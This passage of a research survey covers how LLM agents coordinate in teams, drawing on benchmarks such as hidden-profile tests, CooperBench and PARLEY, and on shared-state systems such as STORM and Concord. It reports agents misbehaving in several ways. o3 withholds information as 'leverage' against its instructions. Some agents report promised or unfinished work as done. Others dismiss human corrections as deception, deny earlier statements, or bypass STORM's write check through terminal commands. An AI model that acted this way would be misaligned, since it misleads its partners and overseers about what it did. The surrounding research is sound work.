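The model's stated confidence also fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, which suggests it detected that something was missing. An agent will only fetch a missing fact if it detects the gap, and weaker models may not. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6 right when the event was hidden, while guessing would have gotten about 27 right. In 76 of the 80 tasks, it named the version in force before the hidden event.

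### Facts that the team holds but does not pool

Agents that together have every fact they need can still fail to find the answer if they share only their conclusions. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen, so exchanging estimates doesn't help. They can settle the question by exchanging the types instead. In a test with 60 such orders, the best formula for combining the agents' estimates got 44 right, and passing on the specifications got all 60 right. Estimates are enough when the agents' observations are independent once the answer is fixed, as with separate sensors on one machine. But an orchestrator that collects only verdicts from its subagents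 may miss information it needs.

Agents often don't pass on the facts they hold. Researchers test this with hidden profiles, a design that the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Some facts are known to the whole group, and these favour a wrong choice. Each member also has private facts, which together reveal the right choice, but nobody knows which of their facts are private.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents planning an evacuation. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and walking trails blocked by a mudslide. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream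 is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but an agent that knows only the shared facts and the planned dam release has little reason to think the release is decisive.

Anthropic ran hidden-profile tests in which groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with groups of Claude Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36% with groups of the other models. Four agents voting by coin flip would produce a majority for the right option 31% of the time. The weaker groups did little better than that, and some did worse, because the shared facts led them towards the wrong answer.

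Li and colleagues found a similar gap on their 65-task benchmark, HiddenBench. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best groups, running Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67%. These models are from 2025, and the result for Mythos 5 suggests that the gap can narrow a great deal. Most of the tasks were also chosen because GPT-4.1 agents usually failed them before discussion but solved them when given all the facts. The benchmark therefore measures how groups handle misleading shared evidence, but gives little indication of how often they encounter it.

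Human groups have the same trouble. On three of the tasks, their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts.

Li and colleagues tested where facts were getting lost by making each agent put everything it knew into its opening message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything was less effective, bringing groups to only 47% on three tasks where GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts scored 73%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered accuracy from 23% to 13%. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, with an improvement of 35 percentage points for three agents and less than one point for seven. However, most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and the larger groups had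 different tasks, so size may not fully explain the difference.

Other experiments also suggest that agents leave relevant facts unmentioned. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the complete transcript of a hidden-profile discussion and asked it to decide, and it did worse than with no notes. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of models with groups of people on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The model groups often never mentioned a card that only one agent had picked at the start, and they brought up such cards less often than the human groups did.

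When agents hold different facts, sharing them is only part of the task. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the data for a calculation among agents and lets them organise themselves. The agents found suitable patterns of communication but still failed to reach correct answers. In *CRAFT* (2026), by Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, agents with different partial views have to build one 3D structure. Across 15 models, those that reasoned better did not reliably coordinate better.

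### Getting the holder to speak

Asking an agent for information is most useful when the agent has too much to send and can't tell what is relevant. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual of 16 or 64 entries and another agent the error code to look up, and tightly limited the length of messages. When the agent with the code asked first, the team answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send what it could without knowing the code, the team got 74 right. Asking first gave no advantage when the whole manual could be compressed into one message.

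A discussion can also be organised to bring out facts before anyone knows to ask for them. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Although the agents never learned that their information differed, GPT-4.1 groups went from 3.7% to 80%, and groups run on two Gemini models rose to 73% and 74%.

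*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) instead has a controller choose who speaks next and what to ask for. For instance, when the conversation becomes repetitive, the controller asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. On HiddenBench, the best version averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. Calling on quiet agents mattered more than any of the controller's other moves.

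The size of that improvement is uncertain. All of the controller's scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they don't cover all 65 tasks, so the controller and turn-taking may not have been scored on the same tasks. The controller also tries out every available move before committing to one, so each turn takes considerably more computation. Li and colleagues' fixed procedure doesn't need this step and may be a better place to start.

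### Withholding when sharing is free

Agents in a hidden profile may keep quiet because they don't realise that a fact is private or important. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment that ruled out that explanation. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four of the 100 pieces of information in the game. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could ask for any piece and send copies of their own at no cost, and they were told to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

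A simple program completed about 204 tasks by asking for what it needed, sending what others asked for and submitting finished tasks immediately. Teams of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many, teams of o3-mini 50%, and teams of o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, only 17%.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 teams reached 95% of perfect play, so they knew how to ask for information and submit their work. They reached only 15% when the software made the requests and the agents answered them. In 39% of its private reasoning, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. It described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing in the game to bargain for. The researchers found no such reasoning from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. They acknowledge that written reasoning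 may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but o3's reasoning is consistent with its behaviour here.

Their case against o3-mini is weaker. They count it as uncooperative because it reached only 17% when the software made the requests. But in the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests and reached 50%, so it may have struggled with the number of requests rather than refused them.

In Grosz and Kraus's terms, o3 behaved as if it lacked the intention that its partners succeed, even though its instructions asked for it. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled its output, to about half of perfect play. Spelling out the rules (ask for what you need, send what others request, submit at once) raised output by 83%. Having the software send the information worked better than either, so a harness should probably copy a fact to whoever asks for it when it can do so safely.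 All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Getting the others to listen

A developer can use two tests to narrow down why a team fails. The first is to give one agent all the facts the team has. If that agent also fails, either the team lacks a fact it needs or the model can't do the task. If the agent succeeds, the second test is to make every agent in the team disclose its facts. If the team then succeeds, its agents weren't sharing enough before. If it still fails, they aren't making good use of the facts they receive.

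Sometimes the receiving agent has too much to work through. When Chu and Shen sent an agent a complete manual of 1,024 entries, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right.

A receiver can also give a fact too little weight because only one agent mentioned it. Imel and colleagues labelled each fact with the names of the agents that held it. A model that made the final decision from this list gave extra weight to facts with several names. When the private facts pointed to the right answer, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The extra names added no evidence, because the experimenters had given several agents the same fact. In ordinary work, several independent reports of the same thing would deserve more weight.

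Agents should not always favour information that only one of them reports. In HiddenBench, a small model was right 91% of the time when it saw only the private facts and 6% of the time when it saw only the shared ones. A gap like this follows from the design, because the private facts are the ones that help. Imel and colleagues therefore built 480 tasks in which helpful and misleading facts could each be shared or private. On average, two small models did no better with a memory that kept the rarest facts than with one that kept facts at random.

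Appointing an agent to disagree has mixed results too. In a test by Li and colleagues, one dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. The Gemini figures call for caution, because the same model without a dissenter scored only 17% on the researchers' set of 18 tasks.

An agent that readily believes a lone colleague is also easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this with a listener that relied on four scouts for information, one of which sometimes lied. The listener was not warned that any scout was unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could catch the lies by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles and hurt against liars, while making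 them more sceptical would do the reverse. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a capable agent apparently doesn't have to trust everyone to the same degree. The scout experiment suggests that it can compare reports and judge each claim on the evidence.

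## Why talking often fails to produce a common understanding

In the hidden-profile tests, groups pooled facts and voted. Cooperating agents usually work more loosely, each doing its own piece of the work and messaging the others at any time. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether free conversation keeps the pieces compatible, and often it didn't, even when the agents wrote long, sensible messages.

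### Two features for one program

For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 652 tasks from twelve open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same program. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a combined solution for every set of features to confirm that they can coexist. But the features usually touch the same code, and in 77% of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflict.

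Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own virtual machine, so it cannot look at its partner's code. It can send a message at any time, which the partner receives at its next step. When both agents have finished, software merges their changes and runs both features' tests on the result. A small language model first clears up trivial clashes, such as different styles of indentation. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

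| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The best pairs of agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half the rate of one agent doing everything. Weak coding doesn't explain this. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, and pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. Splitting the work doesn't explain it either, because pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten.

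Success on a set of 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall is expected if each extra agent added its own feature, since more features then had to work. If the features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each one, and so 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual fall was steeper, so the extra agents probably also interfered with one another. But the sample is small, and these tasks were much easier than the rest of the benchmark.

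### Where to edit and what to build

Messages made almost no difference to the final success rate, though the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two changes alter the same stretch of code and the software cannot combine them. When an agent stated its plan in the first message, the pair had a conflict 29% of the time, compared with 51% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named specific lines more often and asked fewer questions per stated plan. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents ask questions mainly when they are already in trouble.

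With ordinary merging, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 14% to 20%. When automatic tools resolved the simpler conflicts, the pairs reached 28% with or without messages. A better merging tool could therefore do much of what the agents achieved by talking.

Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which is agreeing on where each agent edits, from semantic coordination, which is agreeing on what the code should do. One of their cases involves Jinja, a tool for filling in templates, whose `groupby` filter can group a list of users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the definition of the same function.

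The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit which range. Agent 1 mentioned that `case_sensitive` should be off by default. Agent 2 put both options into its own version to avoid a merge conflict and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

The agents had some reason to concentrate on line numbers. Khatua and colleagues had instructed them to prevent merge conflicts, divide each file into non-overlapping sections and give exact line ranges. The researchers also told them to share their approach, but did not tell them to agree on defaults or behaviour. The researchers report that improving the instructions helped only marginally, but most of the revisions they describe were aimed at merge conflicts. An instruction to agree on the design might have helped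 more.

### Expectations, commitments and unanswered questions

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups.

- Expectation, 42%. One agent clearly says what it is doing, but its partner carries on as if that work were not happening. In one run, agent A announced that it would call B's function for reading global filters, and B said exactly where it would put its code. A then wrote its own part as if B's code would not exist.
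- Commitment, 32%. An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- Communication, 26%. The agents never exchange the information they need. For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, got no answer, and both carried on with their own assumptions.

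In the largest group, then, the necessary message arrived but had no effect. The groups contain 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 runs, so their order by size could easily change in another sample.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents ignore their partners' reports because training teaches models to be wary of claims they can't verify. An agent can't verify a claim about code on another machine, so it relies on what it can see. This is only a hypothesis, and more trust would not solve the whole problem. In about a third of the failures, a partner had not done what it promised, and an agent that believed every report would have built on code that didn't exist. It would help more if agents' promises included something the partner could check, such as the exact first line of a new function.

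Some successful pairs did something like this without prompting, though such exchanges were rare. Both agents confirmed a division of the work, or they assigned each other exact ranges of lines. In other cases, one agent offered two complete plans that specified what each of them would do, and its partner only had to choose.

### Four stages at which a conversation can fail

A pair of coding agents may fail simply because the code is hard. To separate the cost of coordinating from the difficulty of the task, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 puzzles designed to be easy for one agent with all the information. They divided each puzzle so that neither half was enough, and gave the halves to two copies of one model, which could talk for up to 50 exchanges. The collaboration tax is

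$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}},$$

where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score, from 0 to 1, of one agent with the whole puzzle, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of the pair.

Across 11 models, the more capable ones lost less of their solo score when working together. The weakest lost about half, and even the strongest lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a route. Two agents may count squares from different corners of a map or give coordinates in a different order, and one misplaced step makes the rest of the route wrong.

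Sun and colleagues then looked for four kinds of behaviour in the conversations:

- Grounding, in a narrower sense than Clark and Brennan's. Each claim rests on information that one of the agents has. Agents in failed pairs often invented a value, and the later stages could not repair this.
- Querying. An agent asks its partner for a specific fact that it lacks.
- Integration. Before anyone commits to an answer, an agent writes out the facts from both halves together.
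- Re-derivation. The agent that receives a proposed answer works it out again before accepting it.

Successful pairs did each of these more often than failed pairs, and integration was the best predictor of the tax. To test whether the behaviours cause success, the researchers added an instruction for each of the four. Together, the instructions closed about 38% of the gap between pairs and single agents, give or take 14 points. Without the instruction to integrate, the other three still closed 36%, but without the instruction to re-derive, the remaining three closed only 10%. Asking agents to re-derive the answer therefore helped more than asking them to integrate, even though integration was the better predictor. This may be because an agent has to collect the facts from both halves anyway to re-derive the answer.

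The type of puzzle also affected which instruction was more useful. Re-derivation mattered most for spatial puzzles, and asking the partner for facts mattered most when the answer had to satisfy several constraints.

A strong partner can make up for some of a weak one's mistakes. A pair made up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.73, compared with an average of 0.87 for two copies of Sonnet and 0.35 for two copies of GPT-4.1-nano.

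*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies pairs of agents that negotiate over several rounds how to divide resources between their private projects. Single agents could identify the best joint division, but pairs consistently failed to reach it. Some held on to their early proposals or split everything equally when an unequal split would have earned more. Others lost track of earlier rounds or of what an expression referred to. A lack of shared information did not by itself explain these failures. The agents also had to form a joint plan, commit to it and carry it out.

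### Feedback that changes nothing

A misunderstanding does little harm if the partners notice and correct it. The puzzles in *PARLEY* test whether they do, because the tools report many of the agents' mistakes. Pairs of GPT-4o agents attempted each of four puzzles 100 times, with a limit of 30 turns.

| Puzzle | What makes the partners depend on each other | GPT-4o pairs | People in related tasks |
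|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram | One sees four abstract figures in order, and the other has to reproduce the sequence | 34% | 78–96% |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other moves | 55% | about 87% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80–90% |
| Scene | Each sees a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 70–85% |

Overall, the agents succeeded 60.5% of the time. The human figures come from older studies with different formats, so they allow only a rough comparison. The agents came closest to people when comparing scenes and did much worse when they had to describe an abstract figure to a partner who couldn't see it.

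Pairs that needed a long conversation usually failed. Eventually, 37% of the pairs still working at turn 12 succeeded, compared with 19% of those still working at turn 20. The clearest sign of failure was ignoring feedback, which occurred in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. In one tangram puzzle, an agent learned that two of the four figures in its sequence were wrong, tried another sequence that also had two wrong, and then resubmitted the first.

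Errors in checking progress were more common in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones, at 89% compared with 70%. The researchers suggest that successful pairs check more often and so have more chances to make mistakes they can recover from. A raw count of errors is therefore a poor measure of whether a team is in trouble.

They also added six instructions, including never resubmitting a rejected answer, trusting tools over intuition, and changing strategy after two failures. The success rate rose to 70.5% in 200 new conversations. It improved by 7 to 13 percentage points on every puzzle, but 50 conversations per puzzle are too few to be confident in the gain on any single puzzle.

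*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in debates, where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of them and reached agreement badly, for instance too early, in 83.4%. The higher figure is not very surprising, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error.

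Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Successful and failed debates differed in what the group did next. Agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failures and 20% of successes, and they stuck to a misreading of the question in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Agents who started in a correct minority were more than twice as likely to fail to change the outcome as to change it.

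Teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three, but letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%. This fits the point that discussion cannot supply a fact that no agent has.

### Agreement about work that nobody did

Agents that talk to each other can do worse than agents that stay silent. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) put two agents in a simulated house, one controlling a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. Only the humanoid could clean things, fill them or switch them on. The agents started in different rooms, and each kept its own map of what it had seen.

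Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents completed 71% of the tasks when they couldn't talk, 53% when sending a message used up a turn, and 41% when it didn't. Yet talking nearly eliminated duplicated effort. Silent agents chose the same action on the same object at 94% of the steps where both were planning, compared with 1.5% when messages used up a turn. As in CooperBench, the agents used language to avoid interfering with each other but did not get more of the work right.

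About two thirds of the objects the agents named in their messages were ones neither had seen. Some of these mentions were harmless, because agents planning a task have to refer to objects they haven't found yet. But agents that talked also had less overlap in what they saw of the house. By the end of a task, the two agents' observations overlapped by 92% in silent pairs and 67% in pairs penalized for sending messages. A partner's report can save an agent a trip to another room, but if the report is false, neither agent makes the trip that would reveal the error.

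In one episode with free messages, the pair had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put them all on a chair in the dining room. The robot's agent immediately reported that it had moved the kettle. Its partner said it couldn't find the kettle, but then confirmed that this part was complete. The first agent then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, but its partner insisted that the kettle was done and that they should look for the lamp. The first agent accepted this. They failed to find the lamp, agreed to skip it and the backpack, and finally reported placing the kettle on a chair. They had completed none of the task, whereas the same model had completed 83% of it when working in silence.

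Each confirmation looked like the acceptance that Clark and Brennan describe, but gave no evidence about the kettle. The second agent's failed search was better evidence than anything in the later messages, but the agents stopped mentioning it after one exchange.

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes similar episodes in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents based on different models share a group chat and work towards common goals. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When people told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them and cited their logs as evidence, although the logs recorded only that they had searched for it.

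In another case, during a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. A second agent produced the timestamped log, but some others could not find the message and began to doubt the record. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. These episodes show that a false belief can persist in a group that has the evidence against it. They were selected from a field report, so we can't infer from them how common such behaviour is.

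### How people handle the same difficulty

People often misunderstand each other too, so they differ from AI agents mainly in what they do afterwards. A speaker whose description fails usually tries a different one, and a listener who is unsure hesitates or asks. *PARLEY* found that GPT-4o agents often sounded confident when their reading of the picture was unreliable, which gave their partners no cue to offer help. The agents also sometimes gave up a correct position because their partner disagreed, whereas people in joint tasks tend to rely too much on their own point of view.

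Fluent conversation makes a lack of common understanding harder to see. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that models trained on human conversation may produce the outward signs of grounding, such as settling on a common description, without having common ground. It therefore treats successful coordination as better evidence of common ground. In Myers's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Hao Zhu, a CooperBench researcher, similarly says that agents talk like people but have much to learn about how language works socially.

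Seeing a partner's work helps, as Clark and Krych found with the hidden Lego models, but the success of the human developers in CooperBench also shows that skilled people can manage without it.

### Results with newer models

Several of these failure rates come from older models. *PARLEY* used only GPT-4o, and the household study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Pitre and colleagues ran their debates mostly on small or older open-weight models, and the original CooperBench models date from 2025. Current agents would probably do better on the same tests, because Sun and colleagues found a smaller tax for stronger models, but the newer results only partly support this.

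*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports CooperBench results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features. One agent working alone completed 26 pairs, while two agents using the benchmark's standard arrangement completed 13. When software enforced working rules that the agents had proposed and adopted themselves, two agents completed 28. That is too close to 26 to show that two agents are better than one, but it suggests that the drop under the standard arrangement is avoidable.

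On the full benchmark, their system succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier reference result for pairs. These scores leave out 183 of the original 652 tasks, which Du and colleagues found to be broken. If no agent could complete those tasks, the original success rates were all too low, but the ratio between pairs and single agents would be the same.

Letting agents see each other's code helps, but it can also cause them to lose work. CooperBench (2026), in a May report that includes runs with GPT-5.5, gave pairs of agents a shared version-control system. In 32% of the failures, the agents had copied from each other and ended up with identical code that contained only one of the two features. A lead agent that combined the work resolved most conflicts, but 87% of the remaining failures came from an incomplete or broken merge, so building the individual features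 was no longer the main difficulty.

Whether a team helps depends on the model and on how the team is arranged. *TeamBench* (2026) compares single agents with teams whose members have separate, enforced roles. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone. Several models that did poorly alone gained much more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (20 percentage points) and GPT-5.4 (about 16). GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse in teams. A weak agent may benefit from a partner that plans or checks, while an agent that can already do the job has less to gain and more chances to lose something in a handoff.

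Anthropic tested much larger groups. When 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws, the arrangement worked well. The agents specialised, built their own tools and, when running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Agents working independently found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and searched a smaller part of the code. On that part, the two methods did about equally well for the computation they used. The group could tolerate a lot of poor coordination because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work.

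Agents have less room for error when they build a program together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers measured the fraction of proposed changes that were merged, and how much of the code in each agent's files other agents had written. In the 80-agent groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980. They merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

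Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. A high merge rate alone therefore doesn't show that agents have learned to collaborate. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both merged at a high rate and did substantial work on shared files. Giving the agents fixed roles or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference to these results.

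Keeping to separate files can be reasonable, since human teams also divide work to avoid conflicts. But it fails when the parts depend on each other, as A's pricing function and B's invoice page do in the online shop. Every group in the experiment produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace too fast or too slow for human players, so the results can't show which approach is better for building one.

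## Shared records and promises that partners can check

Messages between agents often fail because the receiver ignores them or the sender doesn't do what it promised. Developers can instead keep the common task outside any one agent's context, in a record that ordinary software maintains. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this idea to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs coordinated through a common space of data without addressing one another by name.

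A shared space needs rules about who can change what, and when. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a test in which four agents wrote to the same entry under the rule that the latest write wins. In all 20 trials, agents overwrote one another's work without warning.

### Refusing writes that rest on an outdated view

Many systems give each coding agent its own copy of the program, so that agents don't overwrite each other's work, and merge the copies later. A and B broke the online shop's invoices while working this way. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* presents STORM, a system that puts all the agents in one workspace and checks each write as it happens.

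1. A manager agent divides the work and assigns each engineer agent its own files, though engineers may still read other files and sometimes edit them.
2. The software keeps a version number for every file. When an engineer reads a file, the software notes which version it saw.
3. When the engineer tries to save a change, the software compares every version the engineer has seen with the current one. If they all match, it saves the change and raises that file's version number by one.
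4. If any of them differ, the software refuses the write. It sends back the current contents of the file, what has changed in it, and a list of the other files that are out of date.
5. The engineer then gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

Let $R_i$ be the set of files that engineer $i$ has read, $r_i(f)$ the version of file $f$ that it last saw, and $c(f)$ the current version. The engineer may write only if

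$$r_i(f)=c(f)\quad\text{for every file } f\in R_i .$$

This covers every file the engineer has read, including files it isn't editing. In the shop, B had read the file containing `get_price` before A changed it. STORM would have refused to save B's invoice page, even though nobody else had touched that page, and would have listed the pricing file as out of date.

Each engineer adds a one-line comment with its name and purpose above any code it writes or changes, because version numbers don't show what a colleague is trying to do. Other engineers leave the comment and the code alone unless their own task requires a change. The engineers don't send each other messages.

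The researchers tested STORM on 16 software libraries with most of the working code removed but the tests left in place. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average pass rate across the libraries, and the second is the percentage of all tests passed.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4 / 20.7 | 75.3 / 34.0 | 65.2 / 26.8 |
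| Separate copies, merged later | 63.8 / 24.6 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 44.0 / 18.5 |
| STORM | 82.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 61.4 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

STORM did better than separate copies in every case. Its advantage over a single agent is less clear, because a single agent had the higher average with Qwen and DeepSeek. STORM passed more tests in total, but a few large libraries account for most of the tests. On one of them, Qwen went from 3.6% alone to 74.2% with STORM. On a different library, Sonnet fell from 99.7% alone to 22.1% with STORM.

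The teams also used far more computation than the single agent. With Sonnet, running all 16 libraries cost about $292 under STORM, $212 with separate copies and $66 with one agent. STORM took about 13 hours in total, twice as long as the single agent, even though its engineers worked in parallel. Comparing STORM with separate copies is therefore a better test of its mechanism than comparing it with one agent.

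Without the comments, STORM with Sonnet passed 26.6% of all tests, barely more than separate copies did, and its average fell to 70.9%. This is one comparison with one model, but it suggests that agents need to know what their partners intend as well as which files have changed.

Agents can bypass STORM's check by changing files through terminal commands, which the software can detect afterwards but not prevent. Two engineers can also each work from up-to-date files and still write code that doesn't fit together. Many of the remaining failures arose this way, after the software had accepted the writes.

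### Deciding which changes matter

STORM also raises false alarms. It rejects an engineer's write if a colleague has changed an unrelated function in a file the engineer has read. As the maximum number of engineers rose from four to eight, the share of reviewed changes that were accepted fell from 81% to 67%, though the final results still improved.

*CoAgent* argues that the two standard database methods suit agents badly. Locking whatever an agent is using can make others wait for hours or days. Letting everyone proceed and restarting any job that relied on outdated data can throw away hours of work. Agents also read widely, so most changes to what they have read are harmless, such as a new line in a log file. *CoAgent* has the model judge whether a change undermines its plan and, if so, redo only the actions that relied on the old value. This saves work but makes the result depend on the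 model's judgement.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) still recommends locking when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate on the same entry.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares conditions that software could check just before an action takes effect. The software could check whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, or whether the fact that the action depends on still holds. Suppose an agent is about to give an order of 120 free shipping because the threshold is 100, and someone lowers the threshold to 50. The agent's information is out of date, but its action is still right. Only the last check would allow the action, and developers can use that check only if they can specify in advance which fact matters.

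### Correcting what an agent has already read

Checking writes to the record doesn't help when an agent reads something outdated and passes it on without writing. In one test from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, an agent filed a ticket and then revised it. A second agent read the first version and handed the job on. The software didn't run a check because the second agent hadn't written anything. This happened in 3% of the sessions set up this way.

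Liu and colleagues built Concord, a system that corrects the agent's context directly. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records where it came from, its version, and which part of the source it covers. When the source changes, Concord looks up every affected passage, including those in other agents' contexts, and marks it as stale. If only one part of a file changes, passages from other parts aren't marked.

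Developers choose whether Concord then refreshes the passage, adds a warning, hides the passage from the model, or makes the agent reread the source. The prototype replaces the text directly if the change is small; otherwise, it removes the old text and tells the agent to reread the source.

Liu and colleagues compared Concord with simpler remedies on their 40 question-answering tasks. The last column counts tokens, the fragments of text that models process and developers pay for.

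| What the software did after a file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alerted the agent | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| Made the agent view the changes before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |

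The alerts failed mainly because agents didn't follow up on them. When GLM reread a file after an alert, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it saw the alert but reread no files, it answered correctly in 2 of 8. Correcting the context was more reliable than telling the agent that something needed correcting.

The perfect scores come from a narrow test, in which a file changed immediately after the agent read it. The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing tool. Most importantly, it doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that an agent has already based on an outdated version of a file. If B reads the old `get_price` and plans to call it with one input throughout the invoice page, Concord can correct the function in B's context but leaves the plan unchanged.

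*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) examines this problem in memory that several agents share. It distinguishes between whether a plan agrees with the memory when it is checked and whether the agents complete the task. For actions with serious consequences, developers may also need to tie the check to the action, because the memory could change between the two. An agent may not change its behaviour even after the record is fully corrected.

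### From a proposal to a checked commitment

A record of the files shows what exists now, but partners also need to know what each will do next. In CooperBench, agents sometimes reported promised work as done when it was missing from the program. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way for two agents to make promises that software can check.

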